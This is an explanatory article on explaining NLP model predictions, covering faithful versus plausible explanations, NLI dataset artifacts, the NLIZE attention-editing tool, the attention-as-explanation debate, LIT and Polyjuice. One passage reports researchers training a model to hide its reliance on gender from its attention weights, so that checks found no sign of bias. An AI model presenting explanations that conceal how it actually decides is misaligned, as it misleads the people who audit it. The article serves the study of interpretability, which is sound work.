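# Explaining the predictions of language models: perturbation tools, textual summaries and generated rationales

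## Predictions, forms of explanation and what makes one faithful

An explanation of a prediction is an account of why a machine-learning model gave the output it did. Models for text are mostly neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Such a network returns a label or a sentence without a reason for it. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) counts rules, decision trees and logistic regression among the older techniques that people could inspect directly, and describes how neural networks displaced them by performing better, while being harder to interpret. The field that tries to find the reasons for a model's outputs is called explainability or interpretability, terms that many authors use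 interchangeably.

### From text to probabilities

A text classifier is a function from a text to a probability for each label on a fixed list. For a film review it might return 0.93 for "positive" and 0.07 for "negative", and the label with the highest probability is its prediction. A language model is a function from a text to a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole text is then a product:

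P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

To write an answer, the program draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. A language model can therefore classify an input by writing out the label, and it can write an explanation the same way.

Most large language models are transformers, a design that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out its steps. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers from a table that it learned in training. Attention then mixes the vectors. For the token at position i, the model computes a score s for every position j up to and including i, and turns the scores into weights that are positive and sum to one:

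aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ), with sᵢⱼ = (xᵢW_Q) · (xⱼW_K) / √d

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors at the two positions, W_Q and W_K are matrices of learned weights, and d is the length of the vectors these matrices produce. The model transforms the vectors at the positions j, sums them with weights a, and adds the result to the vector at i. In "the boy dropped the apple because it was rotten", for example, the model can add much of the vector for "apple" to the vector for "it". Another block of weights then transforms each vector separately, and the model repeats both operations over many layers. Finally, another matrix converts the last vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the same exponentiate-and-divide step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. A classifier ends the same way, with one score per label.

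Some networks of the 2010s used attention between two sentences instead of within one. *NLIZE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) presents a visual tool for experimenting on such a network and describes a common design with three stages. The network encodes the words as vectors, aligns the words of one sentence with those of the other, and classifies the pair from the aligned vectors. Given "A boy ate an apple" and "Tom ate an apple", attention aligns "Tom" with "boy" and "apple" with "apple". People can read a grid of attention weights at a glance, which made attention an obvious candidate for an explanation. But the weights are only part of the computation. Ferrando and colleagues point out that the weights leave out the size of the vectors they multiply, so a large weight on a small vector may contribute little.

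### Natural language inference

Much of the research on explanation uses natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The premise "A boy ate an apple" entails the hypothesis "A kid ate fruit", but not the other way round. The same premise contradicts "A boy ate a banana". It is neutral towards "A boy ate a Fuji apple", because it doesn't specify the variety, and towards "Tom ate an apple", because nothing identifies the boy as Tom.

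The contradiction depends on a convention, because one boy could eat an apple while another eats a banana. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, illustrate the problem with two sentences, one reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they report the same sinking and are neutral otherwise. To address this, they tied both sentences to a single scene. They gave crowd workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked them to write one caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. About 2,500 workers produced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with 570,152 sentence pairs. For a tenth of the pairs, four more people chose a label. At least three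 of the five labels agreed in 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed in 58%.

SNLI was large enough to train neural networks, and *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) later extended it to make it useful for studying explanations. Crowd workers marked the words they considered essential to each label, then wrote an explanation using those words. One explanation reads, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

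The way SNLI was collected also introduced a defect. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label, even though the correct label is supposed to depend on the premise. Workers had evidently fallen into habits when writing hypotheses. To contradict a caption, many wrote that nobody was there or that the person was sleeping, so "nobody", "no" and "sleeping" became signs of contradiction. "Animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment, and the sample entailment in the workers' instructions contained "animals" and "outdoors".

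More recently, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found the same cues. The words that most strongly push a hypothesis-only model towards contradiction are "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) suggests that having a language model write the hypotheses does not help. Its hypothesis-only classifier, trained on SNLI, reached 72% accuracy on SNLI pairs and 88% on pairs generated with GPT-4.

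### One prediction, four explanations

In one SNLI example, the premise is "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country" and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping". All five annotators labeled the pair a contradiction. Suppose a model gives the same answer. The explanations below are invented to show the forms that a reason for this answer could take.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
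| Highlight | Scores on the words: "sleeping" 0.6, "inspects" 0.3, all others near 0 |
| Extractive rationale | "man inspects" from the premise and "man sleeping" from the hypothesis |
| Free-text rationale | "A man who is inspecting a uniform is awake." |
| General statement | "The model usually answers contradiction when the hypothesis contains 'sleeping'." |

Usage of the first two terms varies. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, treat them as one class and report an objection that the word "rationale" suggests human intentions. Scoring every word still differs in practice from picking out a few to stand in for the whole text. A subset picked out this way should be compact and sufficient, meaning that the model should give the same prediction from the subset alone. Some researchers also want it to be comprehensive, so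 that the remaining words no longer support the prediction. If a review calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous and I'm not going to waste any more words on it", the first two quoted words are sufficient for the label "negative" but not comprehensive, because the rest of the quotation is also negative.

A free-text rationale can include facts that the input does not contain, which a selection of words from the input cannot do. In one e-SNLI example, the premise describes a race dog running on a track, and the hypothesis describes it running around its yard. The annotator wrote, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

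The general statement is a global explanation because it describes how the model behaves over many inputs, while the other three are local explanations of one prediction. Danilevsky and colleagues reviewed 50 papers, 46 of them on local explanations, but they had set out to survey explanations of predictions and left out most work on general behaviour.

The same survey separates post-hoc explanations, which take an extra operation after the prediction, from self-explaining ones, which emerge from the prediction process itself. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around one input, is post-hoc. Decision trees are self-explaining, and so, by design, are networks in which a selector picks some words and a predictor receives only those. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise against trusting self-explaining models more,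 because inherent interpretability is a claim that needs the same testing as any post-hoc method. Their example is attention, which researchers had treated as interpretable by construction until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on that.

### Faithful and plausible

The last two rows of the table are in tension. According to the free-text rationale, the answer depends on what the man is doing in the premise, but the general statement is that one word of the hypothesis is usually enough. Most readers would prefer the free-text rationale, but that is not evidence about the model.

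Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) illustrates the difference with two extreme cases. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If people were instead asked how they would decide, and then given their own reasons as the explanation, it would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

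Suppose an SNLI classifier receives only the hypothesis, as in the experiment by Gururangan and colleagues, and labels "The man is sleeping" a contradiction because of the word "sleeping." A second network, trained on human explanations, receives the premise, the hypothesis and the label, and writes "A man who is inspecting a uniform is awake." This sentence is true and relevant, and it justifies the label, but it is false as an account of the classifier, which never received the word "inspects" from the premise. Jacovi and Goldberg use this type of system, a text generator trained on human explanations and attached to an already trained model, as an example of explanations that are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful.

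It is harder to show that a model relies on cues in the hypothesis when it also receives the premise. The decomposable attention model, which Liu and colleagues later studied, scored 92.4% on the SNLI test pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 69.4% on the others. The gap suggests that the model relies heavily on the same cues as the classifier. It probably uses the premise too, or it would have done worse on the harder pairs. An explanation of a single prediction should show whether the model used the cues or the premise for that pair, which can't be determined from the two scores.

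Camburu and colleagues hoped that written explanations would help here, since a shortcut that yields the right label need not yield the right explanation. They trained two networks on the hypothesis alone, one to predict labels and the other to write explanations. On the first 100 test pairs, the first network got 66 labels right, while the second scored 6.83 for correct explanations, with partial credit. So it is hard to write a good explanation without the premise. But this doesn't rule out the arrangement above, in which the network that writes the explanation has the premise and the classifier doesn't use it.

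Plausible but unfaithful explanations can do harm. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to put very little attention on words such as "he" and "she" while its predictions still depended on gender. A user who checked the attention weights would have found no sign of bias. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached it. They call this possibly the worst case.

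*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats utility, or whether an explanation helps people reach a goal, as a third, separate quality. Jacovi and Goldberg use a fictional system to show why utility cannot substitute for faithfulness. The system marks random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with better-looking markings, and their decisions would improve, even though the markings had no connection with how the model reached its answers.

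An implausible explanation is just as hard to interpret. If a method attributes a sentiment classifier's prediction to "the" and "a", the method may be wrong, or the classifier may have learned a quirk of its training data.

### The missing gold standard

Annotators' votes provide a reference for checking an NLI label, but no such reference exists for an explanation of the model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot supply one, because anyone who knew the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. The sentences in e-SNLI record why people consider a label correct, which may differ from what led a network to predict it. Correct labels cannot be used to judge faithfulness either, since a faithful method has to explain the model's mistakes as well.

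Anyone who holds a network's weights can recompute every step of a prediction, which is why a printout of the weights counts as faithful. But researchers have no agreed way to get from the arithmetic to a reason that a person can use, and no agreed criterion for when two computations amount to the same reasoning. In practice, they adopt an assumption about reasoning and test one of its consequences. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions behind the existing tests.

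One assumption is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method fails the test if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption with a counterexample. Different sorting algorithms return the same list by different steps, and a good explanation should differ between them.

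Another assumption is that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs, so an explanation that changes a lot after a trivial edit to the input is suspect. Checking for such changes can expose a bad explanation method, but confirming a good one would require checking a huge number of inputs.

The remaining assumption is that some words matter more than others and that each contributes independently. The most common test of highlights relies on this assumption when it deletes the top-scoring words and checks whether the prediction changes. In NLI, independence is doubtful, since "sleeping" contradicts the premise only because of "inspects". Deletion also leaves broken sentences unlike anything in the training data, and the model's confidence may fall for that reason alone.

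Free-text rationales need different tests, because they may not point to any part of the input that could be deleted. Most of these tests edit the input or the rationale and check whether the answer and explanation are still consistent. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests measure only the self-consistency of a model's outputs. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the model may compute the answer and explanation along separate internal paths. They also compared the existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks and got different results for the same models and data, so the tests cannot all be accurate measures of one property. Another proxy for faithfulness is simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict the model's outputs given the explanation.

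Some researchers try to create an answer key by intervening on the model. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) does this with edited models. Suppose a model answers "No" when asked whether Rihanna is a researcher, and does so because it identifies her as a singer. An explanation that mentions her singing is then faithful, while one that cites her album sales is not. Each faithfulness test is scored by the share of such pairs in which it ranks the faithful explanation higher. This method only covers cases simple enough to construct. Sun also cautions that other constructed answer keys may not carry over to new tasks and models. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), which forms part of Sun's thesis, still treats every current measure as a proxy and examines only how far the measures agree.

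Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Any explanation simpler than the model's computation leaves something out, so every method will be wrong about the model on some inputs. Finding one such input only confirms that the method is imperfect. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

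## NLIZE: changing an inference model's words, attention and answer

Researchers who build NLI models often look for errors by hand. They run a sentence pair through the model, replace a word, run it again and print the attention weights to see what has changed. Each experiment needs its own script and usually leads to another experiment. NLIZE (pronounced "analyze") replaces the scripts with one interactive display. Liu and colleagues developed it over about seven months, in weekly meetings with two NLP experts. LIME and similar methods use only a classifier's inputs and outputs, whereas NLIZE also shows the values in between. A user can change the words of a sentence, the attention weights or the answer, and see how the rest changes.

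### Encode, align, classify

NLIZE uses the decomposable attention model, which Parikh, Täckström and colleagues introduced in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016). They argued that NLI often takes little more than matching parts of two sentences. Suppose the premise says that Bob cannot sleep because of thunder and lightning. Without representing the whole sentence, a model can match "cannot sleep" with "awake" to conclude that "Bob is awake" follows, and match "thunder and lightning" with "sunny" to conclude that "It is sunny outside" is a contradiction.

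The model has the encode, align and classify stages common to such networks. Write aᵢ for the encoder's vector for the i-th premise word and bⱼ for its vector for the j-th hypothesis word. The attention stage scores every pair of words, and a softmax turns each premise word's scores eᵢⱼ into weights wᵢⱼ:

eᵢⱼ = F(aᵢ) · F(bⱼ), βᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ

F is a small neural network. The vector βᵢ is a weighted average of the hypothesis words and stands for whatever in the hypothesis matches premise word i. The model repeats the calculation in the other direction to get αⱼ, the match in the premise for hypothesis word j. The classifier uses another small network, G, to compare each word with its match. It then adds up the results for each sentence, and a final network, H, turns the two sums into scores for entailment, contradiction and neutral.

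This model got 86.3% of the SNLI test pairs right, matching the best earlier result with about a ninth as many weights (not counting the word vectors). But the basic version cannot use word order, because a sum is the same in any order. It labels the premise "A band playing with fans watching" as entailing "A band watches the fans play". It also misses contradictions that depend on a single word, such as when a woman closes her eyes in the premise but her eyes are open in the hypothesis. An extended version, with attention inside each sentence and some information about the distance between words, reached 86.8% but made the same two mistakes.

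### Replacing one word

NLIZE takes its replacement words from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. It replaces one noun or verb with a synonym, in the premise or in the hypothesis but never in both, and runs the model on every pair that results. The stability of a prediction is the share of these pairs that keep the original label:

stability = (perturbed pairs with the original label) / (all perturbed pairs)

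If NLIZE generates 100 pairs and 80 of them keep the label, the stability is 0.8. Liu and colleagues warn that the score is very noisy with fewer than ten perturbed pairs, which can happen when a sentence has few words to replace.

A prediction can keep its label while the model's confidence collapses, so NLIZE also plots the three probabilities as a point in a triangle with one corner per label. If C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the positions of the corners and p₁, p₂ and p₃ the probabilities of neutral, contradiction and entailment, the point is at

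C_p = p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + p₃C₃

A prediction of neutral with probability 1 falls on the neutral corner. Three equal probabilities put the point in the centre, and an even split between neutral and entailment puts it halfway between those two corners. A large yellow circle marks the original pair and small grey circles mark the perturbed ones, so a user can see whether the replacements moved the answer slightly or to another corner.

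Liu and colleagues computed the stability of the correct predictions in a development set of about 10,000 pairs. Entailment predictions were much less stable than contradiction or neutral ones. Many of the least stable predictions were already close to the boundary between two labels, so a small shift was enough to change the label. Others changed greatly after a trivial replacement, such as "heap" for "pile".

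Entailment has low stability partly because a premise entails a hypothesis only if the hypothesis is no more specific than the premise. "A boy ate an apple" entails "A kid ate fruit", but replacing "kid" with "toddler" from a thesaurus would change the correct label to neutral, because the boy might be ten years old. A model that changed its answer here would be right, but its stability score would fall. Contradiction is less sensitive to such replacements. "A boy ate a banana" still contradicts the premise if "boy" becomes "lad" or "toddler". WordNet makes the problem worse because it defines synonyms broadly, and Liu and colleagues often found replacements that used obscure words or senses.

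A low score can therefore come from a fragile model, a bad synonym, or a model that correctly changed its answer when the meaning changed. A high score is also ambiguous, since a model that answered "entailment" to everything would have a stability of 1 on every pair. A classifier that never received the premise, like the one Gururangan and colleagues trained, would keep its label through every replacement in the premise. Someone would have to relabel the perturbed pairs to tell these cases apart. Without new labels, the score is useful mainly for choosing which pairs to look at.

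The companion Python library, described in *Visual Interrogation of Attention-Based Models for Natural Language Inference and Machine Comprehension* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018), can also reword a sentence by translating it into several other languages and back into English, which paraphrases the whole sentence if the translations are good. Users supply functions that return their own model's predictions and attention weights, and the library builds the display in a web browser. It also works with a reading-comprehension model, which selects the answer to a question from a paragraph. In one example, a user changed "how many" in the question to "which", and the model still gave the correct answer. Liu and colleagues treat this as a check of robustness, though it could also mean that the type of question has little effect on the model's answers.

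### Editing the alignment

NLIZE draws the attention weights as lines between the words of the two sentences, thicker for larger weights, and as a matrix with a row for each premise word. Clicking on a cell opens a slider that changes its weight, and NLIZE then rescales the row so it sums to one again. Suppose a premise word puts 0.8 of its weight on one hypothesis word and 0.1 on each of two others. Setting the 0.8 to zero raises the other two to 0.5 each after rescaling. The word's match βᵢ is now a different mixture of vectors, and the classifier computes a new answer from it. The word vectors and the network's weights do not change.

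Liu and colleagues used this to investigate the "heap" error. The premise describes a very young child in a red plaid coat making a snowball "in a large pile of snow", and the hypothesis is almost identical. When NLIZE replaced "pile" with "heap" in the hypothesis, the prediction changed from entailment to neutral. The attention display showed that the model had not aligned "pile" with "heap" properly. An expert raised the attention weight between the two words by hand, but the prediction moved only to the boundary between neutral and entailment.

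The alignment was part of the problem, but correcting it was not enough. Liu and colleagues suspect the encoder or the word vectors, which fits how the model works, since alignment determines only which vectors G compares. If G has learned to treat some difference between the vectors for "pile" and "heap" as a difference in meaning, even a perfect alignment will produce weak evidence for entailment.

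In the other case, the premise is "A woman in a green jacket is drinking tea" and the hypothesis is "A woman is drinking green tea". The correct label is neutral, but the model predicted entailment. It had aligned the "green" of the jacket with the "green" of the tea. Beside each sentence, NLIZE can draw a dependency tree, which shows which words modify which. In these trees, the two greens modify different nouns. When the user set the weight between the greens to zero, the prediction changed to neutral.

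This error is easy to understand because the model ignores word order and every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so the model has little besides matching words to base its answer on. Cutting the link leaves "green" without its match and removes some of the evidence for entailment. A useful control would be to cut a correct link, such as the one between "tea" and "tea". If that also changed the answer to neutral, the original edit would show only that the model needs matches to predict entailment, not that it had confused the jacket with the tea.

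The model can also answer correctly when its alignment is bad. For a premise about a couple taking a break from bicycling and the hypothesis "sisters sit next to their bikes", it aligned "taking" with "next", which makes no sense, but still correctly answered neutral. A person who judged the model by its attention display would have expected a mistake.

### Correcting the answer by changing the weights

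The third thing a user can change is the prediction. Dragging its circle to another label in the triangle makes NLIZE search for new network weights that produce the chosen answer. Ordinary training on that one example would do it, but could alter the model in unpredictable ways. NLIZE therefore borrows an idea from the margin-infused relaxed algorithm, an older method for learning from one example at a time, and penalises large changes. It looks for

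argmin over W′ of [ C · J(W′) + ‖W′ − W₀‖² ]

W₀ is the list of the model's original weights, which stay fixed during the search, and W′ is the list of new weights. The loss J(W′) is small when the model with weights W′ gives the chosen label a high probability. ‖W′ − W₀‖², the squared distance between the lists, is the sum of the squared changes to the individual weights. The user sets the constant C, which determines how much the new answer matters compared with staying close to the original model.

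If the loss J is the negative logarithm of the label's probability, raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.9 reduces J from 2.30 to 0.11. With C = 1, this change lowers the total only if the squared distance is below about 2.2, and with C = 10 the limit is about 22. NLIZE searches by gradient descent, taking many small steps that each reduce the total. A neural network's loss can have many separate low points, so the search finds a small change that works but not necessarily the smallest one.

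The user can also choose which of the three stages may change. There are seven combinations that allow at least one stage to change, and Liu and colleagues ran all of them on a pair that the model had labeled entailment but should have labeled neutral. Six brought the prediction close to full confidence in neutral. The exception allowed changes only to the attention stage.

The experts' tentative explanation was that attention combines the meanings of words but does not create new meanings, so a correction has to come from the encoder or the classifier. The equations support this, because changing F can only change the proportions in which the model mixes existing word vectors. If G and H predict entailment for every mixture F can produce, no change to F will correct the answer. Changes to the classifier are much less constrained. They could even correct this pair by raising the neutral score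 for every pair, which would spoil other predictions.

A successful update therefore identifies a place where a small change would remove the error, but it does not locate the error's cause. Liu and colleagues show how far the weights in each stage moved, but judging whether a correction improved the model would also require the updated model's accuracy on other sentence pairs. The comparison of configurations also rests on one sentence pair. Its result is consistent with the "green" case, where editing attention alone succeeded, because a user can set one cell of one matrix to any value, while an update to F must change weights that affect every alignment.

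### How users responded

Liu and colleagues looked for other users to judge NLIZE because, as they acknowledge, the two experts who helped design it were too familiar with it. They first demonstrated it to four visualisation researchers, three of them doctoral students, who complained that the types of prediction were hard to tell apart, the correct label was hard to find and the plots lacked legends. After fixing these problems, they gave five doctoral students in NLP a demonstration and 30 minutes each with the tool.

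Most of the students began by typing two similar sentences, then changed some words or negated the hypothesis and checked the attention and the prediction again. One student found a pair that the model answered correctly despite a wrong alignment, and another that it still answered wrongly after he forced the correct alignment. All the participants found the tool convenient for trying out hypotheses. Some said it might give too little guidance to people who did not already know the model well.

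The sessions are reasonable evidence that specialists can use NLIZE and will find things in it that interest them. They included no comparison with the scripts NLIZE was meant to replace, and no task with a known answer, such as finding a fault planted in the model. They therefore don't show whether users reach correct conclusions about a model, or reach them faster than they would without NLIZE.

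### The dispute over attention

Much of what users learn from NLIZE depends on attention weights, and soon after the tool appeared, researchers began to dispute whether such weights explain predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) proposed that for attention weights to count as explanations, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both requirements on text classification, question answering and NLI, mainly with recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word.

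To test agreement, they ranked words by gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as a word's vector changes, and by the effect of deleting each word in turn. They compared these rankings with the attention weights using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On SNLI, the average τ was between 0.36 and 0.42 for gradients, depending on the label, and 0.43 or 0.44 for deletion. On most datasets, gradients and deletion agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention, but on SNLI deletion did not agree considerably better with gradients than with attention.

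To test the other requirement, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and changed only its attention weights, as a user of NLIZE does. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output probabilities by no more than 0.01 in classification. They often found weights that were almost completely different. In one negative film review, the model put most of its attention on "waste", but moving the attention to "was" produced practically the same prediction. They concluded that a heat map of the original weights would mislead anyone who read it as the reason for the prediction.

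Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on agreement but objected to the altered weights. A trained network computes its attention with parameters learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace had instead chosen new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one explanation among several, and that it is not false just because another exists.

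Their own experiments used the same kind of network on binary classification. First they forced the attention to be uniform. On two news datasets this cost less than one point of F1, a measure of accuracy, so those datasets could not settle anything about attention. They then trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions while attending as differently as possible, using the loss

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

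TVD is the difference between the new network's predictions ŷₐ and the original's ŷ_b, KL measures how far apart their attention weights αₐ and α_b are, and λ sets the balance between them. Wiegreffe and Pinter found such networks, with F1 scores as good as the original's. Their attention was less extreme than the weights Jain and Wallace had found, and less useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter also used attention weights to guide a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with the new network's weights. The original weights evidently carried information about which words mattered. But Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that the new networks should worry anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation from attention.

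Their objection to altered weights applies to NLIZE too, since the trained model would not have produced the edited alignment. How much this matters depends on the question. Cutting the link between the two greens directly tests whether the classifier's answer for that pair depended on the link. It cannot explain why the model made the link, which depends on F and the word vectors.

Neither of the 2019 papers tested the kind of model in NLIZE. Jain and Wallace explicitly left out models that align two sentences in both directions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter left NLI for later work. The decomposable model may give better results. Jain and Wallace blamed the recurrent encoder, because it blends each word's vector with information from the rest of the sentence, so a weight at the position of "waste" is not purely a weight on that word. With a simple encoder that processes words separately, the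 average τ for gradients on SNLI rose to between 0.53 and 0.59. The basic decomposable model also aligns word vectors that contain no information about neighbouring words.

Later results on whether attention explains predictions depend heavily on the task and the model. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a 2022 literature review by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, describes work by Vashishth and colleagues in which altering the attention weights did little harm to performance on tasks with one text but clearly reduced it on tasks with two, including NLI. That would favour attention as an explanation in NLIZE's case. But the review also describes experiments by Mohankumar and colleagues, again including NLI, in which shuffling the weights of recurrent networks barely changed their outputs. A third study in the review, by Neely and colleagues, found little agreement among the established explanation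 methods. If so, attention's poor agreement with those methods is weak evidence against it.

The dispute is unresolved, but many researchers now treat attention weights as a source of hypotheses that need a causal test. Kadem and Zheng (2026) take this position in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Each layer of a transformer computes several sets of attention weights in parallel, called heads, and the usual test sets a head's output to zero and measures how much performance falls. This test can mislead when two heads do the same job, because removing either one has little effect and both look unimportant. An edit in NLIZE could mislead in the same way if another alignment supplied the same evidence. Visual tools have been slower to change, and according to *LLMs Explain't* (2026), many still present attention patterns as grammatical or semantic relations between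 words.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried something close to NLIZE's edits on language models. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which raised the attention these received by 16–24%. The measure this was supposed to improve did not improve significantly in two models, improved over short distances but got worse over longer ones in a third, and got worse in a fourth. They concluded that such words contribute through the information in their vectors, and that how much attention they receive matters little. The models were small, with at most 3.2 billion weights, and the harmful result came from only two runs. The experiment changed attention to whole classes of words everywhere in the model, so it is weak evidence about any single alignment.

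In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) questioned whether people who only want to know which input words mattered need to use attention at all. They pointed out that researchers had already designed other methods specifically to score the importance of input words.

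## Interactive tools for later language models

NLIZE relies on a single grid of attention weights. Transformers have several grids in each of many layers, too many for a user to take in at a glance or correct cell by cell. Later tools still let users change something and observe the result, but mostly had them change the input, which every model has.

### The Language Interpretability Tool

*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) presents LIT, a browser-based program that works with classifiers, text generators and other language models. A user writes a short script that loads a model and a dataset and declares the dataset's fields, which for NLI are a premise, a hypothesis and a label. LIT then opens the panels that suit the task, including a table of examples, the model's predictions and heat maps that show scores for the input words. The user can edit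 an example by hand or have LIT generate variants, for instance by substituting words or translating the text into another language and back. LIT can also show two examples or two models side by side.

In one demonstration, Tenney and colleagues searched a set of film reviews for the word "not". The model had classified all 56 matches correctly. To check whether it really handled negation, they picked a negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie". The word scores suggested that "not" and "ultimate" mattered, so they tested this by editing the review. Removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive.

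The same steps can uncover an error in NLI. In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) used their own sentence generator to find the error below in RoBERTa, a transformer. A LIT user could find it by typing the changes by hand. The user would select a pair with the premise "A woman is holding a baby by a window", copy it and negate the hypothesis in three ways.

| Hypothesis | Correct label | Model's label |
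|---|---|---|
| This woman is looking out the window. | neutral | neutral |
| No woman is looking out the window. | neutral | contradiction |
| This woman isn't looking out the window. | neutral | contradiction |
| This woman is not looking out the window. | neutral | neutral |

The premise doesn't specify where the woman is looking, so every label should be neutral. The user compares "isn't" with "is not". The two mean the same thing, so the difference in the model's answers must come from the form of the words. A heat map might show a high score on "n't", but that would add little, because the user already knows that nothing else differs.

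To test whether the error was general, Wu and colleagues generated negations for 895 pairs that the model had correctly labeled neutral. "Not" and "n't" each changed the model's answer to contradiction about 43% of the time, so the difference between them in the first pair was specific to that pair. Replacing a word such as "the" or "a" with "no" changed the answer 92.8% of the time. This fits the pattern that Gururangan and colleagues found in SNLI, where "no" is a sign of contradiction. In strict logic, a premise that leaves a statement open also leaves its negation open, so most of these changes are probably errors, though Wu and colleagues allow that some may be correct.

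LIT's editor changes only the input, so users cannot test an alignment with it as they can with NLIZE. The evidence that LIT is useful comes from case studies that Tenney and colleagues carried out themselves. These studies demonstrated the tool but did not test whether other people can use it to find errors or explain them correctly.

XplaiNLI, which Kalouli, Sevastjanova and colleagues presented in 2020, compares three kinds of inference method: a symbolic system that applies logical rules, a neural network, and a hybrid of the two. A user enters a sentence pair and gets a decision and an explanation from each. The rules that the symbolic system applied are the actual grounds for its decision. For the neural network, XplaiNLI can only point to features that earlier research had linked to the answers of such models, for example a negation in the hypothesis. When the methods disagree, the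 pair is worth inspecting, but the disagreement does not show why the network answered as it did.

### Counterfactuals to order

Polyjuice, the generator used to find the negation error, is a version of GPT-2 that Wu and colleagues trained further on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. The user supplies a sentence and can add a code for the type of change, such as negation, insertion or swapping phrases, or blank out part of the sentence so that only that part changes. A filter discards results to which the original GPT-2 assigns a much lower probability than to the input.

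Unlike NLIZE's WordNet synonyms, Polyjuice's edits can deliberately change a sentence's meaning. For example, Polyjuice can turn "A dog is embraced by the woman" into "A woman is embraced by the dog", which has the same words in a different order. The basic model in NLIZE ignores word order, so an edit like this would expose that weakness. Crowd workers rated 86% of Polyjuice's variants of SNLI sentences as fluent.

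People still have to supply the correct label for each new sentence, but labeling an NLI counterfactual took about 36 seconds, compared with about two minutes to write one by hand. The 36 seconds includes time spent on counterfactuals that Wu and colleagues later discarded. The new labels also remove the ambiguity in NLIZE's stability score. One NLI model classified 91.6% of the original pairs correctly, but only 72.3% of the counterfactuals whose correct label had changed.

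Wu and colleagues also tested whether Polyjuice reveals things that users would otherwise miss. They showed 13 graduate students a model's decision on whether two questions were duplicates, with a score for each word, and let them try up to ten edits of their own. The students then predicted the model's answers to six new counterfactuals. They were wrong on 45% of those that Polyjuice had generated and a program had selected as surprising, almost as often as if they had guessed. The selection favoured cases that contradicted the word scores, so a high error rate was likely. The result shows that the students did not know how the model would answer these cases, but it does not show that seeing them would have helped the students predict other answers.

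Polyjuice's codes do not cover every useful change, and in some contexts the tool slightly favours negative words. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports that some of its outputs still contained the placeholders for blanks. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) raises the more basic objection that the model under study only helps to select the counterfactuals, not to write them.

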